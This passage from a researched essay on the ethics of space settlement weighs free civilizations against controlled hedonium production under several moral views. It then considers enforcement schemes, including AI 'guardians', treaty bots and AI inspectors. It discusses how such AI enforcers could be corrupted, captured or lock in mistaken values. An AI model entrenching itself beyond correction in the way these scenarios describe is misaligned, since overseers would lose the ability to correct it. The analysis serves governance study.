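|---|---|---|
| v_C = 0.1, 1 free system in 10,000 turns hellish | 9,000 | 9 |
| v_C = 0.9, 1 in 10,000 turns hellish | 1,000 | 1 |
| v_C = 0.1, 1 in 100 turns hellish | 89 | 0.09 |
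| v_C = 0.1, 1 in 10,000 turns hellish, and every other free system uses 0.1% of its resources for agony | 820 | 0.8 |

In the second row, the designer includes most of the pluralist gains, so freedom adds much less. Lowering v_C below its value in the first row would barely strengthen the case for free civilizations, because even at zero the threshold would rise only from 9,000 to 10,000. A pluralist defending free civilizations would therefore strengthen the case more by showing that they are safe than by showing that hedonium is worthless.

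The third and fourth rows test the premise that the added suffering is limited. If one free system in 100 turns hellish and *d* is 1,000, controlled production is better even for someone who gives suffering no extra weight, since the left side is 0.89 and the right side is 10. Routine exploitation can also make controlled production better, even if very few systems turn hellish. With *d* at 1,000 and *w* at 1, freedom is better in the basic case only if fewer than about one system in 1,100 turns hellish. Nobody knows whether free civilizations could be that safe, so the premise of limited added suffering has the least evidence.

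However, assuming that controlled production never fails biases the comparison in its favor. If its expected share of hellish systems were 1 in 20,000, the thresholds in the first row would double. If a failed hedonium site were ten times as bad as a hellish free system, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would cause as much expected suffering as a free civilization's 1 in 10,000. Freedom would then be better for any *w*, because it would produce more value and no more expected suffering.

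If a hedonist values a good hedonium system at 100 and a good free system at 1, the left side is about −99, so free civilizations could be better than controlled production only if they were safer. Suppose that, on average, one hedonium system in 1,000 turns hellish, compared with one free system in 10,000. Free civilizations would then be better if *wd* were more than about 110,000.

### Moral views on outweighing suffering

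Most people seem to give suffering some extra weight. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) found that participants on average wanted at least three happy people for every unhappy one before they judged a population better than none. In a pilot study, 172 people imagined pushing a button to create a new world that included ten people who generally suffer. The median participant wanted 100 happy people for each unhappy one. If we read these ratios as values of *w*, free civilizations win at a weight of 3 and lose at 100 in the basic case with *d* at 1,000. The questions were about generally unhappy people, so the answers may reveal little about how people would weigh torture.

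**Classical utilitarians** set *w* at 1. Sotala and Gloor explain that such utilitarians may consider 10²⁰ happy lives as good as 10²⁰ miserable lives are bad. They might therefore accept astronomical suffering if it were unavoidable in creating even more happiness. But they are also hedonists, so they would probably want to use the resources for hedonium. If a good hedonium system is worth 100 and *d* is 1,000 for both arrangements, they would choose hedonium unless its chance of failure was above about 9%. The natural supporter of free civilizations is someone who adds up goods and bads in the same way but also counts goods other than happiness.

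**Prioritarians** think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so their value of *w* depends on how badly someone suffers. Suppose a prioritarian thinks a small improvement matters 50 times as much for a mind in agony as for a flourishing one. If we treat this as a weight of 50 on hellish suffering, they would choose controlled production in the basic case if *d* were 1,000 but free civilizations if *d* were 1. Sotala and Gloor add that future technology might create states worse than anything a human brain can experience, and a prioritarian would give minds in those states even more weight.

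**Some people think nothing can outweigh torture.** In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, which Sotala and Gloor cite, the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child, and some citizens leave when they find out. Someone who agrees with those citizens gives torture infinite weight, so they would choose the arrangement with less expected torture, however small the difference, and consider the gains of pluralism only if the amounts were equal. This could lead them to favour free civilizations if a single mistaken design were the greater danger, but they would rather leave the resources unused than accept either risk.

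In an online exchange, MacAskill objected that such views imply strange choices when probabilities are tiny. Someone who holds one would have to prevent a one in a trillion trillion trillion chance of a single life of suffering, even if that meant giving up a trillion certain lives of bliss. Magnus Vinding of the Center for Reducing Suffering replied that this mixes a question about value with a separate puzzle about tiny probabilities, and that he would still prevent the life of extreme torture if it were certain. His reply is fair, but choices about space always involve small probabilities, so anyone with this view must also solve that puzzle.

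**Minimalists** deny that anything has positive value independent of the problems it solves. Ajantaival (2024) argues that other theories rely on an "offsetting premise", that enough good can always make up for any amount of bad, and that their defenders rarely justify it. The premise implies that a life with years of unbearable agony and enough pleasure is better than a completely untroubled one. Sotala and Gloor describe a related view, that making existing people happy matters more than making new happy people, and on either view an empty galaxy would not be a tragedy.

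Freedom can still be useful to a minimalist. Ajantaival discusses how autonomy and cultural diversity can help reduce suffering and other problems. Some minimalists also count violations of autonomy as bad in themselves. They might object to a designed society whose members wanted to change its laws and couldn't. That objection would not apply to hedonium, which has no such desire.

Critics reply that minimalism has absurd implications of its own. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) responds to one such objection, "near-perfect paradise vs. small hell". For example, if 10²⁰ people each had a wonderful life with one pinprick in it, a minimalist who added up pain might consider this worse than a thousand people in hell. A minimalist can avoid this conclusion by giving unbearable suffering absolute priority over pinpricks, but this raises the puzzle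 about tiny probabilities again.

**Rights-based views** don't fit the rule well, because they often forbid justifying one person's suffering by another's happiness. Sotala and Gloor note that extreme, inescapable suffering could violate a right to meaningful autonomy. Both arrangements could violate this right, and some may think that a fixed design violates it even if everyone is happy. Responsibility matters too. A designer whose hedonium suffered would have caused the suffering directly, while the founders of a free civilization could say that their descendants chose to be cruel, though this excuse is weaker if the founders knew that some descendants almost certainly would.

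### When value has a ceiling

The break-even rule assumes that a thousand good systems are a thousand times as good as one. On this unbounded view, a wonderful civilization that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the best possible value, because there are about 20 billion galaxies within reach. Forethought acknowledges that such views can seem fanatical. On these views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a hundred billion people living wonderful, free lives in our solar system.

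Value might instead have an upper limit. A limit on the value of the whole universe makes little practical difference, because the universe probably contains so many other civilizations that ours could change the total only slightly, and a smooth value function is almost linear over small changes. A limit matters much more if it applies only to the difference that humanity makes. The result then depends on whether goods and bads are added together before the limit applies or each has its own limit.

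To illustrate the size of this effect with invented numbers, suppose that *x* good systems have a value of *x*/(*x* + 1), so one system achieves half of the possible value and a thousand achieve 99.9%. As in an earlier example, the choice is between a million free systems, of which 100 turn hellish, and a million controlled systems, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that all of them do. A good controlled system again counts for a tenth of a good free one, and each hellish system is as bad as a good free one is good.

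| How value adds up | Free civilizations | Controlled production (average) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 999,800 | 99,890 |
| One limit, with bads subtracted from goods first | 0.999999 | 0.9998 |
| Separate, equal limits for goods and bads | 0.01 | 0.9998 |
| A limit for goods only, with each hellish system counting −0.5 | −49 | −49 |

If value has no limit, free civilizations are about ten times as good as controlled production. If a single limit applies to goods and bads combined, both arrangements come close to the maximum. If goods and bads have separate limits, the hundred hellish systems cancel out almost all the value of the free civilizations, while controlled production usually has no hellish systems. If only goods have a limit, both arrangements are far worse than leaving space empty, and the gains from free civilizations are too small to matter.

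MacAskill and Moorhouse give a more extreme example of separate limits. If a civilization filled all 10²² star systems within reach and used one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things, it would devote one star system's worth of resources to them. That could deprive the future of more than half of its possible value.

They find problems with each version. On the single scale, a few good systems can make a huge difference when goods and bads otherwise balance. A future with a million galaxies of suffering and enough good galaxies to cancel them out would be as good as extinction, but adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great. A limit on bads is also hard to accept, because once suffering was near the limit, a vast amount more would hardly count. They conclude that the least implausible of these bounded views may be the one that limits goods but not bads. If so, a ceiling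 on value is unlikely to make free civilizations easier to defend.

Forethought reaches a similar result for a future in which rival powers carry out some of their threats. A mostly great future is then likely under only one of the views it considers. On that view, value has a ceiling, goods and bads are measured on a single scale, and bads don't weigh very heavily.

### Are pleasure and pain equally cheap?

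How bad a hellish system is depends partly on how efficiently matter can produce pain. Shulman's assumption that matter can produce pain and pleasure equally efficiently comes from a 2012 essay, which the EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits with introducing the term "hedonium". Let *H* be the pleasure that hedonium produces per unit of energy, and *D* the pain per unit of energy from matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible. By default, Shulman expected that *H* = *D*.

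The worst human pains appear stronger than the best pleasures, which may seem to be evidence against this claim. Shulman attributes the difference to evolution. A deadly injury ends all chances to reproduce, while a single sexual act adds only a little, so natural selection favored stronger pain from injury than pleasure from sex. A designer of digital minds would not face this constraint.

If *H* and *D* are equal, a small group of benevolent people could make the total positive. Suppose that a free civilization devotes 1% of its resources to hedonium and 0.1% to deliberate agony, and the rest produce nothing very good or bad. It would then contain ten times as much happiness as suffering. If suffering took a twentieth as much energy to produce as happiness, the civilization would contain twice as much suffering as happiness. Equal efficiency would also limit *d*. If a hedonium system were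 worth 100 ordinary good systems, a system optimised for agony would be 100 times as bad as an ordinary good system is good, and the threshold for *w* in the basic case would be about 90.

Knutsson doubts that the comparison has a clear meaning. He imagines someone asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, and measuring them in "fearons" and "pridons". The question has no answer unless each unit is defined. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in feeling that a mind can notice. But a machine designed to maximise such differences could reach an enormous score without suffering very severely, so the score might seem misleading. Knutsson adds that even if *H* and *D* were equal, hardware for producing pain might be cheaper or easier to build.

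Other work gives conflicting answers on whether pleasure and pain belong on one scale. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen argues that they are opposite sides of a single dimension of experience. Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, uses neuroscience to argue that they are not symmetrical. Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* lists many effects of pain that have a counterpart in pleasure. Both can create strong memories, for example, and the urge to escape pain corresponds to the urge to continue pleasure. Two experiences could match on every item on this list and still differ in how much they matter morally.

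Some people use Shulman's evolutionary explanation to argue that human intuitions exaggerate the importance of suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* answers that evolution may also have biased people in the other direction. Creatures that want to survive almost no matter what they endure have a motive to believe that life's pleasures make up for its pains. People also have as little experience of the worst possible suffering as of the greatest possible pleasure, so humility doesn't clearly favour treating the two as symmetrical.

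The reply also warns that intense suffering may have been useful to animals because they had to compete. If future minds compete in similar ways, their worst feelings could remain stronger than their best ones, even if a designer could make the two equally strong. This is a greater concern for free civilizations than for hedonium.

### What offsetting leaves out

Shulman also suggested how free civilizations could offset the suffering they cause. When a commenter on his post about how quickly civilizations could spread worried that people might run games and simulations full of suffering minds, Shulman replied that people like to make up for possible wrongs when it is cheap, as they do with carbon offsets and once did with Catholic indulgences. He argued that a passionate minority could create enough hedonium, which is matter optimized for pleasure, to offset a much larger quantity of unpleasant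 simulations, because the simulations' designers would aim for entertainment rather than the most pain per unit of energy.

The balance of pleasure over suffering can look very favourable to free societies. If cruel games used 1% of a civilization's energy, and hedonium produced a thousand times as much pleasure per unit of energy as the games produced suffering, the minority making hedonium would need only 0.001% of the energy to offset that suffering.

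A carbon offset can prevent harm because it removes carbon dioxide from the same atmosphere that the buyer polluted, but hedonium around another star would leave every victim of a cruel game in as much pain as before. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that calling such a total satisfactory overrides the judgement of the worst-off minds, some of whom would say that nothing could compensate for their suffering. Failing to create hedonium, by contrast, goes against nobody's wishes if no existing mind wants or needs it.

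A utilitarian can reply that people often accept pain for the sake of pleasure. They usually do so within their own lives, though, and can say afterwards whether it was worth it. A surgeon may hurt a patient to cure that patient, but few people think the surgeon may torture one patient to delight a thousand strangers. Utilitarians who accept torture in that case can consistently accept Shulman's offsets. Everyone else has a reason to want the minority to spend its resources on rescuing the victims, or on paying the players to use characters that feel nothing.

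### Choosing without knowing which view is right

Few people are certain about any of these moral views, and Forethought thinks high uncertainty is appropriate. One way to decide is to average over the views according to how plausible each seems, but the answer can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose someone thinks *w* is equally likely to be 1 or a million. The average is about 500,000, far above the threshold of 9,000 in the basic case with *d* at 1, which favors controlled production. But the same person could instead fix the badness of suffering and let the value of happiness vary, so that a unit of happiness is worth either 1 or a millionth. Its average value is then about 0.5, which is equivalent to a weight of 2 and strongly favors free civilizations.

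Averaging is even harder if one of the views gives torture infinite weight, because any chance that this view is correct, however small, would determine the choice. An alternative is to imagine that each view has a delegate who bargains with the others, and that delegates for more plausible views have more influence. A delegate who thought torture infinitely bad could push hard for precautions but couldn't dictate the choice.

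The delegates would have a lot to trade because they care about different parts of the rule. Pluralists mostly want a high v_F, while those who focus on suffering want a low r_F. Forethought concludes from its own uncertainty that we should try hard to prevent threats that destroy value, even at some sacrifice, and give a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy.

Suppose a safeguard made free civilizations 1% less valuable but reduced the share of hellish systems from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. With *d* at 1,000, controlled production would then be better only if *w* were more than about 890, up from about 9. Someone who weighted suffering 100 times as heavily as happiness would switch to preferring free civilizations. A pluralist who gave suffering no extra weight would also favor the safeguard, because it would raise the average value of a free system from 0.90 to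 0.99. Only those who gave suffering enormous or infinite weight would still prefer a controlled project that never failed.

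## Limits that would leave civilizations mostly free

Many people who prefer controlled production might accept free civilizations if a few limits could prevent most astronomical suffering. Since a civilization can repeal its own laws, an outside authority would have to enforce these limits.

### A ban on creating minds that suffer severely

The most direct limit would outlaw cruel games with sentient victims, eternal punishment, the use of agony to control workers, and the creation and torture of minds to carry out a threat. Most citizens would lose little freedom, since they could still create minds that feel ordinary sadness and frustration. Historians who wanted to simulate a real war in full detail would lose more. Aviel Parrack imagines a "suffering floor" of this sort in a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. It would apply even in private virtual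 worlds where people could change almost everything else.

Enforcing the ban would require a reliable test for which minds are suffering, and nobody has one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests minimum design standards that would avoid part of the problem. Sentient digital minds would have to be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and express a wish to leave their circumstances. People will probably never agree on which systems are conscious, so the rules arguably shouldn't depend on such agreement and could instead cover every system with certain observable abilities, such as long-term memory and stable goals. Inspectors then wouldn't have to decide whether a system feels anything before checking whether it can complain.

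These standards would not protect subprocesses that suffer. Protecting them might require restricting whole classes of ordinary software, which would make the ban limit civilizations' freedom far more.

### A way out for every mind

A right to leave, or to end one's existence, could protect minds from conditions that no lawmaker foresaw. Since owners can restart minds from backups, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. With that wording, if a worker quit on Tuesday, the owner could still restore Monday's copy, which hadn't objected to anything. To close this loophole, Tuesday's objection would have to protect every earlier copy from the same conditions.

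A mind that leaves also needs somewhere to go, so the enforcing authority could run a refuge around each star. If the refuge ran its residents as slowly as Hanson's retired ems, 0.1% of the star's energy could support every mind in the system.

Governments would lose some of their power over individuals. A prisoner could choose the refuge over a cell, so the refuge might have to confine dangerous people itself. The rule also would not protect minds that suffer but don't want to leave.

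### Inspection by outsiders

Neither rule would work if outsiders couldn't see what was happening inside a civilization's computers. Inspectors would need access and enough scientific knowledge to recognise suffering, and citizens would lose some privacy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that surveillance, which can help stop terrorists and people plotting a coup, can also help an authoritarian government find dissenters.

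Jacob Watts, another commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, proposes a less intrusive system. A network of machines would look for one kind of dangerous activity, instantly delete all irrelevant data, and have little power except to alert others. Watts would also match the scrutiny to the danger, so the head of a laboratory whose work has military uses might need close oversight, while there might be no need to read the diaries of poor farmers.

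Watts is mainly concerned with superweapons. Building one might require enormous equipment, which inspectors could notice long before the weapon was ready. But torturing digital minds requires only a computer, so inspectors looking for suffering would have to examine nearly every computer.

Civilizations would also fear spies. If their defence depends on moving habitats unpredictably, an inspector who revealed the habitats' positions could enable an attacker to destroy them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI negotiators could share secrets, report only the deal they reached and forget the rest. An AI inspector could similarly report only whether it had found a violation and forget the rest, though the civilization would have to trust that it did.

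### A ban on certain values

Another proposal is to forbid creating minds that value only expansion, like the Locusts, or only cruelty. This could stop some of the worst competitors before they gain power. Carlsmith calls such prevention the classic answer to rivals with a built-in advantage, but he also finds it frightening and compares it to Cronus eating his children so that they couldn't overthrow him.

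Enforcing the ban would require an authority that could read motives, because locusts who knew about the ban would pretend to want something else. The values might also develop gradually, because minds that start to want power for its own sake may gain an advantage over those that want it only as a means. If each generation valued growth slightly more than the last, there might never be a clear point at which the authority should intervene.

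Rules about conduct would be less intrusive. The philosopher Toby Ord, also commenting on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, favours binding all settlements to a common constitution that would rule out hostile acts against other settlements, advanced weapons prepared for such acts, and improper attempts to seize new territory. Locusts could have any goals as long as they stayed within their borders. But Ord's constitution would not stop a sadist from torturing minds at home, so it would need to include the ban on creating minds that suffer severely.

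### Settlement in stages

All of these limits would be easier to impose before settlers leave. Kovic (2021) argues from a moderately suffering-focused utilitarianism that people have a duty to make space colonization as safe as possible, and that this requires starting work on governing it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers an international agreement against sending probes to settle other stars, at least for a while or unless widely approved. Society could use the delay to work out, with superintelligent help, how to govern settlement.

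Without an agreement, one country or company might decide for everyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that 10 billion probes would be enough to send one to each reachable galaxy. If each probe weighed one kilogram, accelerating them all to 99% of the speed of light would take at least as much energy as the Sun gives off in a fraction of a minute. If defenders have the advantage in space, latecomers might never be able to undo the result.

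An authority could permit a few settlements, watch how they develop, and allow more only if they go well. Other settlers would have to wait, and some distant galaxies would become unreachable in the meantime. The trial would reveal common failures much more easily than rare ones. If 100 settlements all avoided disaster, the risk for each could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 settlements without a disaster. Even then, the trial might end too soon to detect evolutionary drift, which could take millions of years to do harm.

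Ord illustrates the trade-off for extinction with a simple model. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet, and any survivors can resettle the rest. The total risk is lowest with about six planets, which provide enough backups while keeping down the number that could destroy the others. With a million planets, the risk rises to about 63% per century. Suffering has no similar optimal number of planets, because a happy planet doesn't undo the agony of minds on another. For someone who only wants to prevent suffering, even the first extra settlement adds risk unless it can rescue victims elsewhere.

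Ord also suggests settlements that couldn't cause a galactic disaster. Some would have no people and only collect energy or produce pure happiness. Others would keep to simple technology, or have inhabitants who live in virtual worlds and can't affect anything outside. The settlements that produce pure happiness would be a form of controlled welfare production and carry its risks. Inhabitants of virtual worlds couldn't attack other stars, but they could still torment one another.

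### Enforcing rules across light-years

Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, proposes judging models of interstellar government by their technical capability, political feasibility and long-term sustainability. A distant capital that relied on reports and fleets would struggle to meet even the technical criterion. If a civilization 1,000 light-years away began torturing minds, the news would take 1,000 years to reach the capital. A fleet sent in response would take at least another 1,000 years to arrive, and might then be unable to get past the civilization's defences.

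In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford answers Deudney's warnings about war and tyranny by proposing stronger institutions. The United Nations could take more responsibility for space, or states could create a World Space Agency. Eventually, planets could form a federation. Such a federation could work within the solar system, where messages take hours at most, but a federation of stars would need local officials who could act without waiting for instructions.

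Those officials would need to know when to intervene. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) asks whether outsiders should try to stop isolated colonies from sliding into dictatorship or always respect their independence. Limits that cover only severe suffering are a compromise. Under them, a colony could become a dictatorship as long as it didn't torture anyone or prevent people from leaving.

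AI might be able to enforce rules indefinitely, without dying or changing its goals. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how decision-makers could write a constitution, build an AI with the goal of enforcing it, and give that AI the necessary power. They could store copies of the AI in several places and reload the original to check on later versions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests "treaty bots", third-party AIs that enforce an agreement between two sides. Such agreements could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them.

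### Guardians in every settlement

The participant in Stone's online discussion who imagined a galaxy with 10,000 hellish star systems also proposed a way to prevent them. A superintelligence would create identical guardians, and one would travel with every settlement. Their values would be almost impossible to alter, even in response to new evidence, and could last for trillions of years. Each guardian would mostly act alone, but their shared values would let them coordinate loosely across the galaxy.

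Stone had imagined much the same system but hated its implications for liberalism, so the 2025 post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists requirements for a governance system instead. The system must spread at least as fast as settlers do, and it must be impossible to overthrow, manipulate or avoid. It must know every route to a galactic disaster or astronomical suffering, observe any activity along those routes, and have the power to stop it. Stone admits that these requirements for knowledge and power "basically describe God". The system must also be able to deal with emerging alien civilizations.

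Fixed values would protect the guardians from corruption but also preserve their makers' mistakes. If the makers wrongly believed that a common type of program couldn't suffer, every guardian would ignore its suffering forever. Stone suggests that a central authority could send updates at the speed of light as knowledge improved. But anyone who took control of that authority could change every guardian within reach of its signal.

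Several commenters think Stone is too pessimistic. Buck expects people to find a way to enforce laws, for example by sending AI monitors with settlers. Lukas Finnveden argues that travel between stars is so slow and difficult that very intelligent AIs will probably exist first and have plenty of time to find good solutions, provided people learn to align them with human aims. Stone hopes this is right but worries that technology could advance faster than wisdom. Even one mission that could spread by itself might start an uncontrolled expansion, though faster ships launched later could perhaps catch up with a slow one.

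Finnveden's argument is a good reason not to treat today's proposals as the best available. But finding a solution in time wouldn't ensure that everyone adopted it. A government that cared little about digital minds could have superintelligent advisers and still launch early to claim more territory. The optimistic case therefore depends partly on an agreement to delay settlement, or on all the leading powers wanting the solution.

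### Stone's plans for a vulnerable universe

Stone's *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (February 2026) returned to the question of what to do if a single civilization could destroy a galaxy. Such a disaster becomes almost inevitable when the actors in space are numerous, have different values and are powerful enough to cause it. Removing any one of these conditions would reduce the danger. Stone wants to reduce it while using most of the resources in space for good, avoiding s-risks and preserving free will.

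A law could cap each civilization's resources below the amount needed to cause a galactic disaster. An enforcer with far more resources could easily stop anyone who exceeded the cap. Stone worries that the enforcer might become corrupt, develop different values or cause the disaster itself. Monitoring communications and drawing borders would also be in "deep tension" with free will. Civilizations could instead agree to join forces against any that grew too large, but among billions, some would probably reject the cap and pool their resources.

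A cap would do much less to prevent suffering than to prevent physical disasters. Some of the weapons Stone fears might require the energy of many stars, whereas a civilization with just one star could torture trillions of minds. A cap might still help a little by making it harder for a cruel civilization to spread.

Civilizations could diverge less without any enforcement if advanced ones converged on the same moral views. Stone considers this one of the best reasons to be less worried. To prevent suffering, though, they would have to agree that subordinate minds matter, and perhaps on which programs have minds, in addition to agreeing not to destroy the galaxy. Alternatively, settlers could install the same AI in every star system and update it from a central location, but Stone warns that this location would be a dangerous single point of failure.

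People could reduce the number of powerful actors by staying near home or sending out only machines. Stone and Ord both include machines that produce happiness directly. But if aliens exist, staying small might leave them in charge of the galaxy. Stone declines to choose a plan, partly to avoid locking in any particular future, and expects a superintelligence to replace any plan people make now. The immediate priorities would be to align AI and reach a position from which society can choose wisely.

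### Too little control and too much

Carlsmith describes a conflict between the dangers of too little control and those of too much. Too little control might let Locusts spread and sadists do as they like. Attempts at control could produce totalitarian rule, or merely a stagnant and incompetent regime that ends exploration and growth. He warns against comparing a competitive world with one's favourite version of control, because a real attempt may produce something much worse. He also doubts that anyone could foresee every conflict within the controlling system. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least from Locusts.

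The powers that prevent cruelty would also be useful to a tyrant. A guardian that can inspect every computer and overrule cruel governments can also find dissidents and overrule kind governments. If it controls the refuge too, it can decide who escapes. Nautilus' *Why Colonizing the Galaxy Is the Highest Good* argues that a unified tyranny would be harder to maintain across the distances of space. Guardians would remove most of this protection, because a tyrant would no longer need to send orders from a distant capital. If the guardians' makers were tyrants, or if someone corrupted the design before launch, every settlement would have its own local tyrant from the beginning.

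Even guardians that worked perfectly could make civilizations more alike. Another commenter, OscarD, suggests that galactic security may require some conformity. Guardians that forbid only a few acts would require less of it than guardians that decide how people should live.

### Thin and thick guardians

A thin guardian would enforce one rule, such as a ban on creating minds that suffer severely, and leave everything else to the inhabitants. A thick guardian would shape a whole society, including its laws, its education and the kinds of mind it could create. The thick guardian could prevent more disasters because it would deal with their causes. For example, it could stop a cruel ideology from spreading, while a thin guardian would have to wait until someone tried to create a victim.

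If a thin guardian failed, it would most likely do nothing, leaving civilizations about as dangerous as they would be without it. A faulty thick guardian could harm everyone directly because it would already control much of their lives. The table uses invented numbers to compare the two guardians across a million star systems.

| Arrangement | Hellish systems from separate failures | Chance that one guardian fault makes every system hellish | Expected number of hellish systems |
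|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 100 | None | 100 |
| Thin guardian | 10 | 1 in a million | 11 |
| Thick guardian | 0.1 | 1 in 5,000 | 200 |

The thick guardian prevents almost every separate failure but still doubles the expected number of hellish systems, because its rare faults affect every system at once. If the chance of such a fault were 1 in 100,000, the expected number would be about 10, slightly lower than with the thin guardian. Nobody knows the real chances. The thick guardian would also give up many of the pluralist gains, a loss the table leaves out.

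Watts hopes people could one day understand a guardian's mind well enough to show that it could not do anything outside its task. But a narrow task may still require broad powers. A guardian that enforced the ban on severe suffering would have to inspect almost every computer and be strong enough to overrule the local government. Someone who captured it would gain those powers, whatever the guardian's original purpose.

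A guardian that only protected the right to leave could do less. It would need to ensure that every mind could send a request and reach the refuge, but it wouldn't need to judge anyone's feelings or read private thoughts. It would protect workers and prisoners who could ask for help, but not suffering subprocesses or minds designed never to ask.

Several guardians could also check one another. Suppose each star system had three guardians, and any intervention required two of them to agree. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two were corrupt would be about three in a million. As with several designs for hedonium, though, a shared mistake about suffering would defeat this protection, because all three guardians would ignore the same victims.
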